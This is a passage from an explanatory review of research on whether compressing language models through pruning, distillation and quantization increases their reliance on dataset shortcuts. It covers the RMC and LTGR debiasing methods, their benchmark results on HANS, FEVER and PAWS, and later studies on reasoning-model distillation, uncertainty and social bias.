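RMC closely follows LTGR (Long-Tailed distribution Guided Regularizer), a method Du and colleagues introduced in the 2021 study of shortcuts. LTGR is based on two findings about how models learn.

Models favour common words that go with a particular label. The team ranked the words in the training data by a combination of how often each appears with a label and how strongly it predicts that label. The top 5% were mostly function words, punctuation, numbers and negations. To see which words the model used, they applied Integrated Gradients, which starts from an all-zero input, moves to the real one in small steps, and adds up how much each word affects the predicted probability along the way. In 25.3% of MNLI's training examples, the most influential word was in the top 5%, and in 66.0% at least one of the three most influential words was. On FEVER the figures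 were 10.8% and 31.4%. The most influential word was also usually in the sentence written by a crowd worker. In MNLI that sentence is the hypothesis, and it contained the most influential word in about 95% of the examples labelled "contradiction" or "neutral".

This is more direct evidence of shortcuts than the easy–hard gap, but the team calculated influence only for the classifier on top of BERT. The classifier receives one vector for each word, and BERT has already mixed information from the other words into each vector. A high score for "not" could therefore partly reflect the words around it.

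The team also found that models learn shortcuts early. They divided MNLI's training data into a half with strong shortcuts and a harder half without them, then trained BERT on the shortcut half first. This quickly raised accuracy on ordinary validation data, and training on the harder half then lowered it. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, had already shown such early learning with an artificial shortcut. They added a number to some MNLI hypotheses, and the number usually matched the correct label. Early in training, BERT was right almost every time the number matched the label and wrong almost every time it didn't.

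LTGR combines both findings into a shortcut score b between 0 and 1. An example scores higher if one of its two most influential words is in the top 5%, and if the model relies on mostly the same words after one epoch as it does at the end. LTGR then smooths the teacher's probabilities with the same formula as RMC, but with 1 − b as the exponent instead of d. Unlike RMC, LTGR uses a student the same size as the teacher and has no floor, so an example with b = 1 gets equal probabilities for all labels. LTGR raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 52.2% to 58.0%, and DistilBERT's from 53.8% to 55.9%, without lowering either model's MNLI accuracy.

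The smoothing formula is older than LTGR. It appears in *Mind the Trade-off*, where the exponent is 1 − β. To get β, Utama and colleagues train a limited model that sees only the shortcut, such as how many words two sentences share, and take the probability it assigns to the correct label. Their method raised the full BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left its MNLI accuracy at 84.3%, but it requires knowing the shortcut in advance. In their follow-up paper, Utama and colleagues replaced the limited model with a copy of BERT trained on a small sample of the data, which picks up whatever shortcuts are easiest to learn. With the same smoothing, this raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 67.7% and lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.6 points.

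Du's 2021 paper cites *Mind the Trade-off* as a basis for LTGR, but the compression paper cites only the follow-up. RMC adds the score based on pruned models, the floor α, and the use of a full-sized teacher for a compressed student. He and colleagues, including Du, later proposed another variant that estimates the shortcut from the teacher's own confidence.

### What RMC achieved

Du and colleagues tested RMC on MiniLM and on BERT with 40% of its weights removed. They compared it with plain fine-tuning and four other methods. Plain distillation uses the teacher's probabilities unchanged, and uniform smoothing applies d = 0.9 to every example. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already predicts confidently. Just Train Twice trains BERT first, then trains the compressed model with more weight on the examples BERT got wrong. The table shows percent accuracy on the OOD sets and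 the average F_bias, which is the compressed model's proportional loss on OOD data relative to BERT-base's.

| Model and training | HANS | Sym1 | Sym2 | PAWS (Wikipedia) | PAWS (Quora) | Average F_bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 59.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 48.9 | 34.7 | 1 |
| **40% of weights removed** | | | | | | |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.7 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 46.6 | 32.4 | 1.101 |
| Plain distillation | 56.2 | 58.4 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 33.2 | 1.063 |
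| Uniform smoothing | 56.5 | 60.7 | 65.8 | 47.2 | 33.8 | 1.036 |
| Focal loss | 56.7 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 46.2 | 32.1 | 1.054 |
| Just Train Twice | 56.3 | 58.1 | 64.9 | 47.3 | 33.7 | 1.057 |
| RMC | 58.6 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 47.6 | 34.3 | 0.990 |
| **MiniLM** | | | | | | |
| Plain fine-tuning | 51.4 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 46.8 | 31.0 | 1.162 |
| Plain distillation | 53.7 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 46.7 | 31.8 | 1.103 |
| Uniform smoothing | 53.8 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 46.8 | 32.2 | 1.085 |
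| Focal loss | 55.6 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 1.089 |
| Just Train Twice | 55.7 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 47.0 | 32.9 | 1.083 |
| RMC | 57.8 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 47.0 | 33.4 | 1.041 |

RMC has the best accuracy in every column, apart from a tie with Just Train Twice on the Wikipedia part of PAWS. On HANS, it recovered 3.9 of the 5.1 points lost to pruning and 6.4 of the 8.4 points that MiniLM had lost. Its lead over the next-best method there is about two points for each model, which is probably more than chance. Some of its other leads are very small. On Sym2, its lead over uniform smoothing with the pruned model was 0.6 points, or about four examples.

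RMC doesn't always beat the other methods on F_bias. With MiniLM, it ties with uniform smoothing on FEVER, at 1.017. On QQP, it scores 1.038, almost the same as plain fine-tuning (1.039) and worse than plain distillation, uniform smoothing and Just Train Twice. The QQP result reflects how F_bias works more than a weakness in RMC. RMC made MiniLM more accurate than plain distillation did on QQP's development set and on both parts of PAWS, but it gets a worse F_bias score because its accuracy rose more on the development set than on PAWS.

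With an average F_bias of 0.990, the pruned model appears slightly more robust than BERT-base, but only because its F_bias fell to 0.897 on FEVER. It stayed above 1 on MNLI and QQP. BERT-base also had only plain fine-tuning, and RMC might well help it too, since similar smoothing raised the full model's HANS accuracy by six to eight points in experiments by Utama and colleagues. If it did, compression could still reduce robustness as much as before. Du and colleagues didn't test this by training an uncompressed BERT with RMC.

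RMC also narrowed the accuracy gap between easy and hard examples, from 16.1 to 14.4 points for the pruned model and from 17.7 to 15.7 for MiniLM. Most of this came from the hard examples, where accuracy rose by 1.0 and 1.7 points, while accuracy on the easy ones fell by 0.7 and 0.3. These changes are consistent with the models relying less on clues in the hypothesis, but they are small compared with the gains on HANS.

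### Is the difficulty score responsible?

The comparison with uniform smoothing should show whether treating each example differently helps. Du and colleagues describe d = 0.9 as the same level of smoothing that RMC uses. But for d to average 0.9 on MNLI, the average variance would have to be 80% of the maximum, which is very unlikely if most examples have low variance. In the earlier example, d = 0.9 lowers the top probability only from 0.95 to 0.93, while d = 0.5 lowers it to 0.76. RMC may therefore have done better partly because it smoothed more. Du and colleagues also tuned α for each task but used one fixed setting each for uniform smoothing, focal loss and Just Train Twice.

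In a control experiment for LTGR, Du and colleagues shuffled the shortcut scores so that each training example got another example's score. HANS accuracy still rose from 52.2% to 55.3%, a little over half of the full method's gain. On MNLI's hard examples, the shuffled scores lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while the real scores raised it by the same amount. Accurate scores therefore helped, but much of the improvement on HANS didn't depend on them. Utama and colleagues likewise found that distillation without smoothing raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%. The compression paper has no shuffled control for RMC. It also doesn't compare RMC with LTGR, so it can't show whether scores from pruned models work better than scores based on words.

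RMC also takes longer than plain fine-tuning, since it needs five pruned models and a fine-tuned teacher before training of the final model can start. Du and colleagues tried it only on distilled and pruned models, not on quantized ones.

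## How was the paper received, and does its finding hold for newer models?

Du has cited the result as evidence that compression makes language models less robust, while other researchers treat the question as unsettled. Newer studies offer some support for the result in distilled models. Most of the recent work on pruned and quantized models measures knowledge, uncertainty or social bias, so it provides only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

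### Du's later work

In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on why language models learn shortcuts and how to prevent it. The survey, later published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, traces shortcuts to the training data, the model and the fine-tuning process. It cites the compression paper in its discussion of the model, where Du, He and colleagues argue that smaller models depend more on quirks of the data because they have less capacity. They also write that compressed models are "significantly less robust" than the originals, but they don't mention how much the loss of robustness varied between tasks.

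The survey also presents the hypothesis that training based purely on data and statistics falls short on tasks that need a deeper understanding of language. The compression results do little to test this, since Du and colleagues trained the full-sized and compressed models on the same data.

In 2023, He and colleagues, including Du, applied the smoothing to the training labels instead of the teacher's outputs. Their method, Soft Label Encoding (SoftLE), treats high confidence as a sign of a shortcut. When they trained a teacher on FEVER, it gave its answer more than 90% probability on over nine tenths of the ordinary examples and about eight tenths of the OOD ones, which is a modest difference to base a method on.

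For each training example above the threshold, SoftLE uses the teacher's confidence to calculate a shortcut degree s, then moves that much of the label to a meaningless extra class. An MNLI label of (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1 − s, 0, s). The student trains on ordinary labels for two epochs, then on the altered ones, and ignores the extra class when making predictions.

SoftLE raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.1% but lowered it on MNLI from 84.5% to 81.2%. On FEVER, accuracy rose on the development set (85.6% to 87.5%) and on both the first version of FEVER-Symmetric (55.1% to 60.3%) and the second (62.2% to 66.9%). The older method from *Mind the Trade-off*, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance, did better on both MNLI and HANS. The SoftLE experiments covered only full-sized models, and He and colleagues don't cite the compression paper.

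The New Jersey Institute of Technology, where Du was working in 2023, also lists a project called *Towards Effective Detection and Mitigation for Shortcut Learning*. It runs from October 2023 to September 2027, with $400,000 from the US National Science Foundation. The project aims to detect shortcuts in individual examples, features and whole tasks, reduce them by changing the data and the training, and test the methods in two medical systems. The description doesn't mention compression.

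### How others have used the paper

Liu and colleagues, whose pruned models stayed robust, cite the preprint and come close to disputing it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) cites the published version as one of four studies that together give "at best an ambivalent picture" of whether a model can generalize well, be robust and be compressible at once.

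The paper doesn't seem to have become a standard reference for work on compressing large models. Three 2026 benchmarks of compressed language models, discussed below, don't cite it, even though they were motivated by the same concern that ordinary accuracy scores miss some of the damage from compression.

### Can training make a model both robust and compressible?

Barsbey and colleagues found that a large learning rate can make image classifiers both less reliant on spurious correlations and easier to compress. In one experiment, they trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training images but was uninformative in the test images. The test accuracy of a ResNet18 network ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%, depending on the learning rate. To measure compressibility, they removed between 10% and 90% of the network's filters and calculated the average share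 of its test accuracy that remained. This share ranged from 25% to 77%. Both accuracy and compressibility tended to rise with the learning rate.

In their explanation, networks learn simple shortcuts early, and a large learning rate quickly inflates the network's scores, making it very confident in the shortcut's answers, including the wrong ones. Suppose a network choosing between two labels scores the shortcut's answer 2 points higher than the alternative. Its loss is about 2.13 on an example where the shortcut fails and 0.13 on one where it works, a ratio of 17. If training doubles the scores, the losses become 4.02 and 0.018, and the ratio rises to about 220. The few examples that contradict the shortcut then dominate training and push the network to abandon it. RMC, by contrast, is designed to keep the compressed model from becoming confident about shortcut examples.

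The gains varied. A Swin Transformer pretrained on a large image collection, the closest case to fine-tuning BERT, improved only from 40.9% to 48.2% on its worst group of celebrity photographs. A simple network on another dataset barely improved.

These results don't refute Du's. Barsbey and colleagues measured how much accuracy survived pruning on data where the shortcut is useless, but didn't compare this with the loss on ordinary data, so their results don't show whether pruning itself increases reliance on the shortcut. The results do give a reason to repeat Du's comparison at several learning rates, since Du and colleagues used only one.

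### Distillation in reasoning models

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The company DeepSeek distilled its large reasoning model R1 by fine-tuning smaller models on solutions R1 had written, so they learned to imitate R1's text instead of its probabilities.

Fu and colleagues tested whether the models' answers depended on their reasoning or on a hint. They replaced a model's reasoning with random reasoning and, separately, added a hint that gave a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is w". Ideally, random reasoning would change the answer and a wrong hint would not. R1 met this standard on five of six mathematics and logic tasks, and each of three distilled students met it on three.

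Size alone doesn't explain the difference. QwQ-32B, which has the same size and base model as one of the distilled students, also met the standard on five tasks. It was trained mainly by reinforcement learning (practising on problems and receiving a reward for correct answers). But Fu and colleagues judged success by statistical significance, so some of the failures were small. Wrong hints reduced that distilled student's accuracy by 2.5% on average. They reduced the accuracy of an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model by 5.3%, and that version also met the standard on three tasks.

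Another of their experiments is closer to Du's. They added irrelevant numbers to 500 mathematics problems, for example by inserting "given that a = 7 and b = −5" into a question that uses neither. They calculated the share of its accuracy that each model lost, using Du and colleagues' formula for Δ. They also trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on the same set of problems, one by distillation and the other by reinforcement learning. The distilled copy solved more of the original problems but fewer of the altered ones. When another team applied reinforcement learning to a distilled model, its accuracy rose on both sets and the gap between them narrowed.

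This resembles MiniLM's result, in which the distilled model had a higher MNLI score than a model pretrained from scratch but not a higher HANS score. In both cases, distillation improved performance on familiar examples more than on misleading ones. However, Fu and colleagues compared two ways of training a small model, not a compressed model with its original. Being distracted by an irrelevant number is also not quite the same as relying on a feature that predicted the answer during training.

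### How a student can learn a shortcut its teacher ignores

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) deliberately added a shortcut to their training images in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*. They distilled large image classifiers into small ones that only had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. In the training images, they pasted a digit into a corner to match the bird, with 0 for spoonbills, 1 for flamingos and so on. The digits in the test images were random.

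The teachers had never learned to use these digits, and their accuracy stayed above 97%. But on the training images, a student could match the teacher's outputs from the digit alone. The table shows the test accuracy of students that copied only the outputs and of students trained with SubDistill, which also matches the parts of the teacher's internal states that matter for the task. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

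| Teacher and student | Images with digits | Teacher (%) | Outputs only (%) | SubDistill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | None | 98.0 | 90.8 | 93.6 |
| | Half | 97.6 | 83.9 | 91.7 |
| | All | 97.2 | 45.6 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet101 to MBNetv4 | None | 98.4 | 90.0 | 96.8 |
| | Half | 98.0 | 62.7 | 92.7 |
| | All | 98.4 | 32.0 | 66.9 |
| ViTB16 to EffFormerv2 | None | 99.6 | 91.9 | 96.4 |
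| | Half | 99.6 | 72.7 | 92.1 |
| | All | 99.6 | 24.0 | 58.3 |

Copying the teacher's internal states wasn't enough by itself, since three other methods that do so scored between 24.3% and 61.6% when every image had a digit. Chormai and colleagues attribute SubDistill's better result to a closer match between student and teacher. They also covered parts of the images to see which parts each model relied on. The SubDistill student relied mostly on the bird, while the student trained only on the teacher's outputs relied mostly on the digit.

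A distilled model's robustness can depend heavily on the distillation method, and a robust teacher doesn't guarantee a robust student. RMC adjusts only the teacher's outputs, so it would probably work poorly if every training example contained the shortcut. The student would be less confident, but its training still wouldn't teach it to use the bird.

The experiment is limited evidence about compression for two reasons. Chormai and colleagues tuned every method on images with random digits, images that a developer unaware of the shortcut wouldn't have. They also didn't train the small models without a teacher, so the results can't show whether distillation is worse than ordinary training.

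### Pruning, quantization and distillation side by side

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) is the broadest comparison of compression methods, covering seven methods and more than 40 datasets. Its main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are about 70 times the size of BERT-base. The table shows each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original model's score. Wanda and SparseGPT pruned half the weights, while AWQ and GPTQ store each weight in 4 bits. The Minitron models and Low-Rank Clone combine pruning with distillation.

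| Original | Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Wanda | 83.7 | 40.2 | 84.3 |
| | SparseGPT | 85.5 | 47.5 | 93.0 |
| | AWQ | 99.8 | 87.4 | 98.9 |
| | GPTQ | 99.9 | 81.2 | 97.2 |
| | Minitron-Depth | 92.3 | 47.0 | 83.8 |
| | Minitron-Width | 95.1 | 61.4 | 79.1 |
| Qwen | Wanda | 90.4 | 79.2 | 96.6 |
| | SparseGPT | 93.4 | 76.5 | 96.2 |
| | AWQ | 99.0 | 95.4 | 101.6 |
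| | GPTQ | 99.1 | 99.1 | 102.9 |
| | Low-Rank Clone | 91.9 | 57.3 | 101.5 |

The robustness score combines tests on noisy text and unfamiliar data. It allows a rough comparison with Du's results, though it wasn't designed to expose shortcuts. Both Minitron models lost more robustness than knowledge, as Du's findings for distillation would suggest. Low-Rank Clone lost more knowledge than robustness, and none of the pruned models in the table lost more robustness than knowledge. Across all the compressed models, robustness tended to follow overall performance, unlike safety, fairness and privacy.

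Pruning usually harmed reasoning far more than knowledge. von Rad and colleagues traced part of this to the sample text that pruning methods use to decide which weights matter. When they replaced general web text with mathematics and reasoning problems, a pruned Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 36.9% to 55%. As in Liu and colleagues' work with HANS-style examples, the pruned model's abilities depended strongly on the data used to guide the pruning.

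Quantization now offers the best overall balance of efficiency and quality, but Du and colleagues didn't test it.

### Are compressed models overconfident?

Two newer studies bear on Du and colleagues' claim that compressed models are overconfident on easy examples. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) examines a related question for 12 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its benchmark uses six-option multiple-choice questions and conformal prediction, a technique that selects a set of answers for each question. The technique adjusts its selection rule on separate questions so that the set contains the right answer about 90% of the time. A model that needs larger sets is more uncertain.

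Storing only the weights in 4 bits usually changed little. For Llama-3.1-8B, one such method raised accuracy from 66.3% to 67.6% and enlarged the average set from 2.45 answers to 2.53. Removing half the weights with Wanda lowered accuracy to 43.7% and enlarged the average set to 2.94 answers. On reading comprehension, under one of the benchmark's two scoring rules, the average set grew only from 1.13 answers to 1.19 as sparsity rose to 30%, then jumped to 1.41 at 40% and 2.24 at 50%.

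Larger sets are not conclusive evidence against Du's claim, because a set can grow when a model is uncertain or when it is overconfident. When an overconfident model is wrong, it gives the right answer a low probability, so the technique has to include more options to capture that answer. The benchmark also doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, directly measured confidence in wrong answers. They compressed three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using 11 quantization and pruning methods, and tested the models on factual questions. Even after mild compression, the models got 22% to 35% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong. Under mild to moderate compression, their median confidence in these newly wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6.

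That is not clear evidence of overconfidence either, because Wu and colleagues had rescaled the confidence scores to match how often answers were correct. On that scale, about half of the answers with a confidence of 0.5 should be wrong.

### Rare facts and stereotypes

Wu and colleagues tested compressed models on PopQA, a set of questions grouped by how well known their subjects are. The models were still most accurate on well-known subjects but usually kept a smaller share of their original accuracy there than on obscure ones. This is evidence against a general rule that compression hurts rare cases most, which Du's easy–hard gap might suggest. It doesn't contradict Du, because how well known a fact is differs from how easily a shortcut gives the answer.

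Wu and colleagues' tests of social bias come closer to measuring shortcut use, because a model can rely on a stereotype about who does a job instead of the sentence's content. Compression didn't consistently increase the models' preference for stereotypical answers. When Llama-3.1-8B was quantized to 3 bits with one method, its preference for stereotypical answers rose by about 6 points in examples about men and fell by about 4 in examples about women, leaving the total almost unchanged. On a broader bias test, overall changes ranged from a 5-point decrease to a 4-point increase, and most were decreases.
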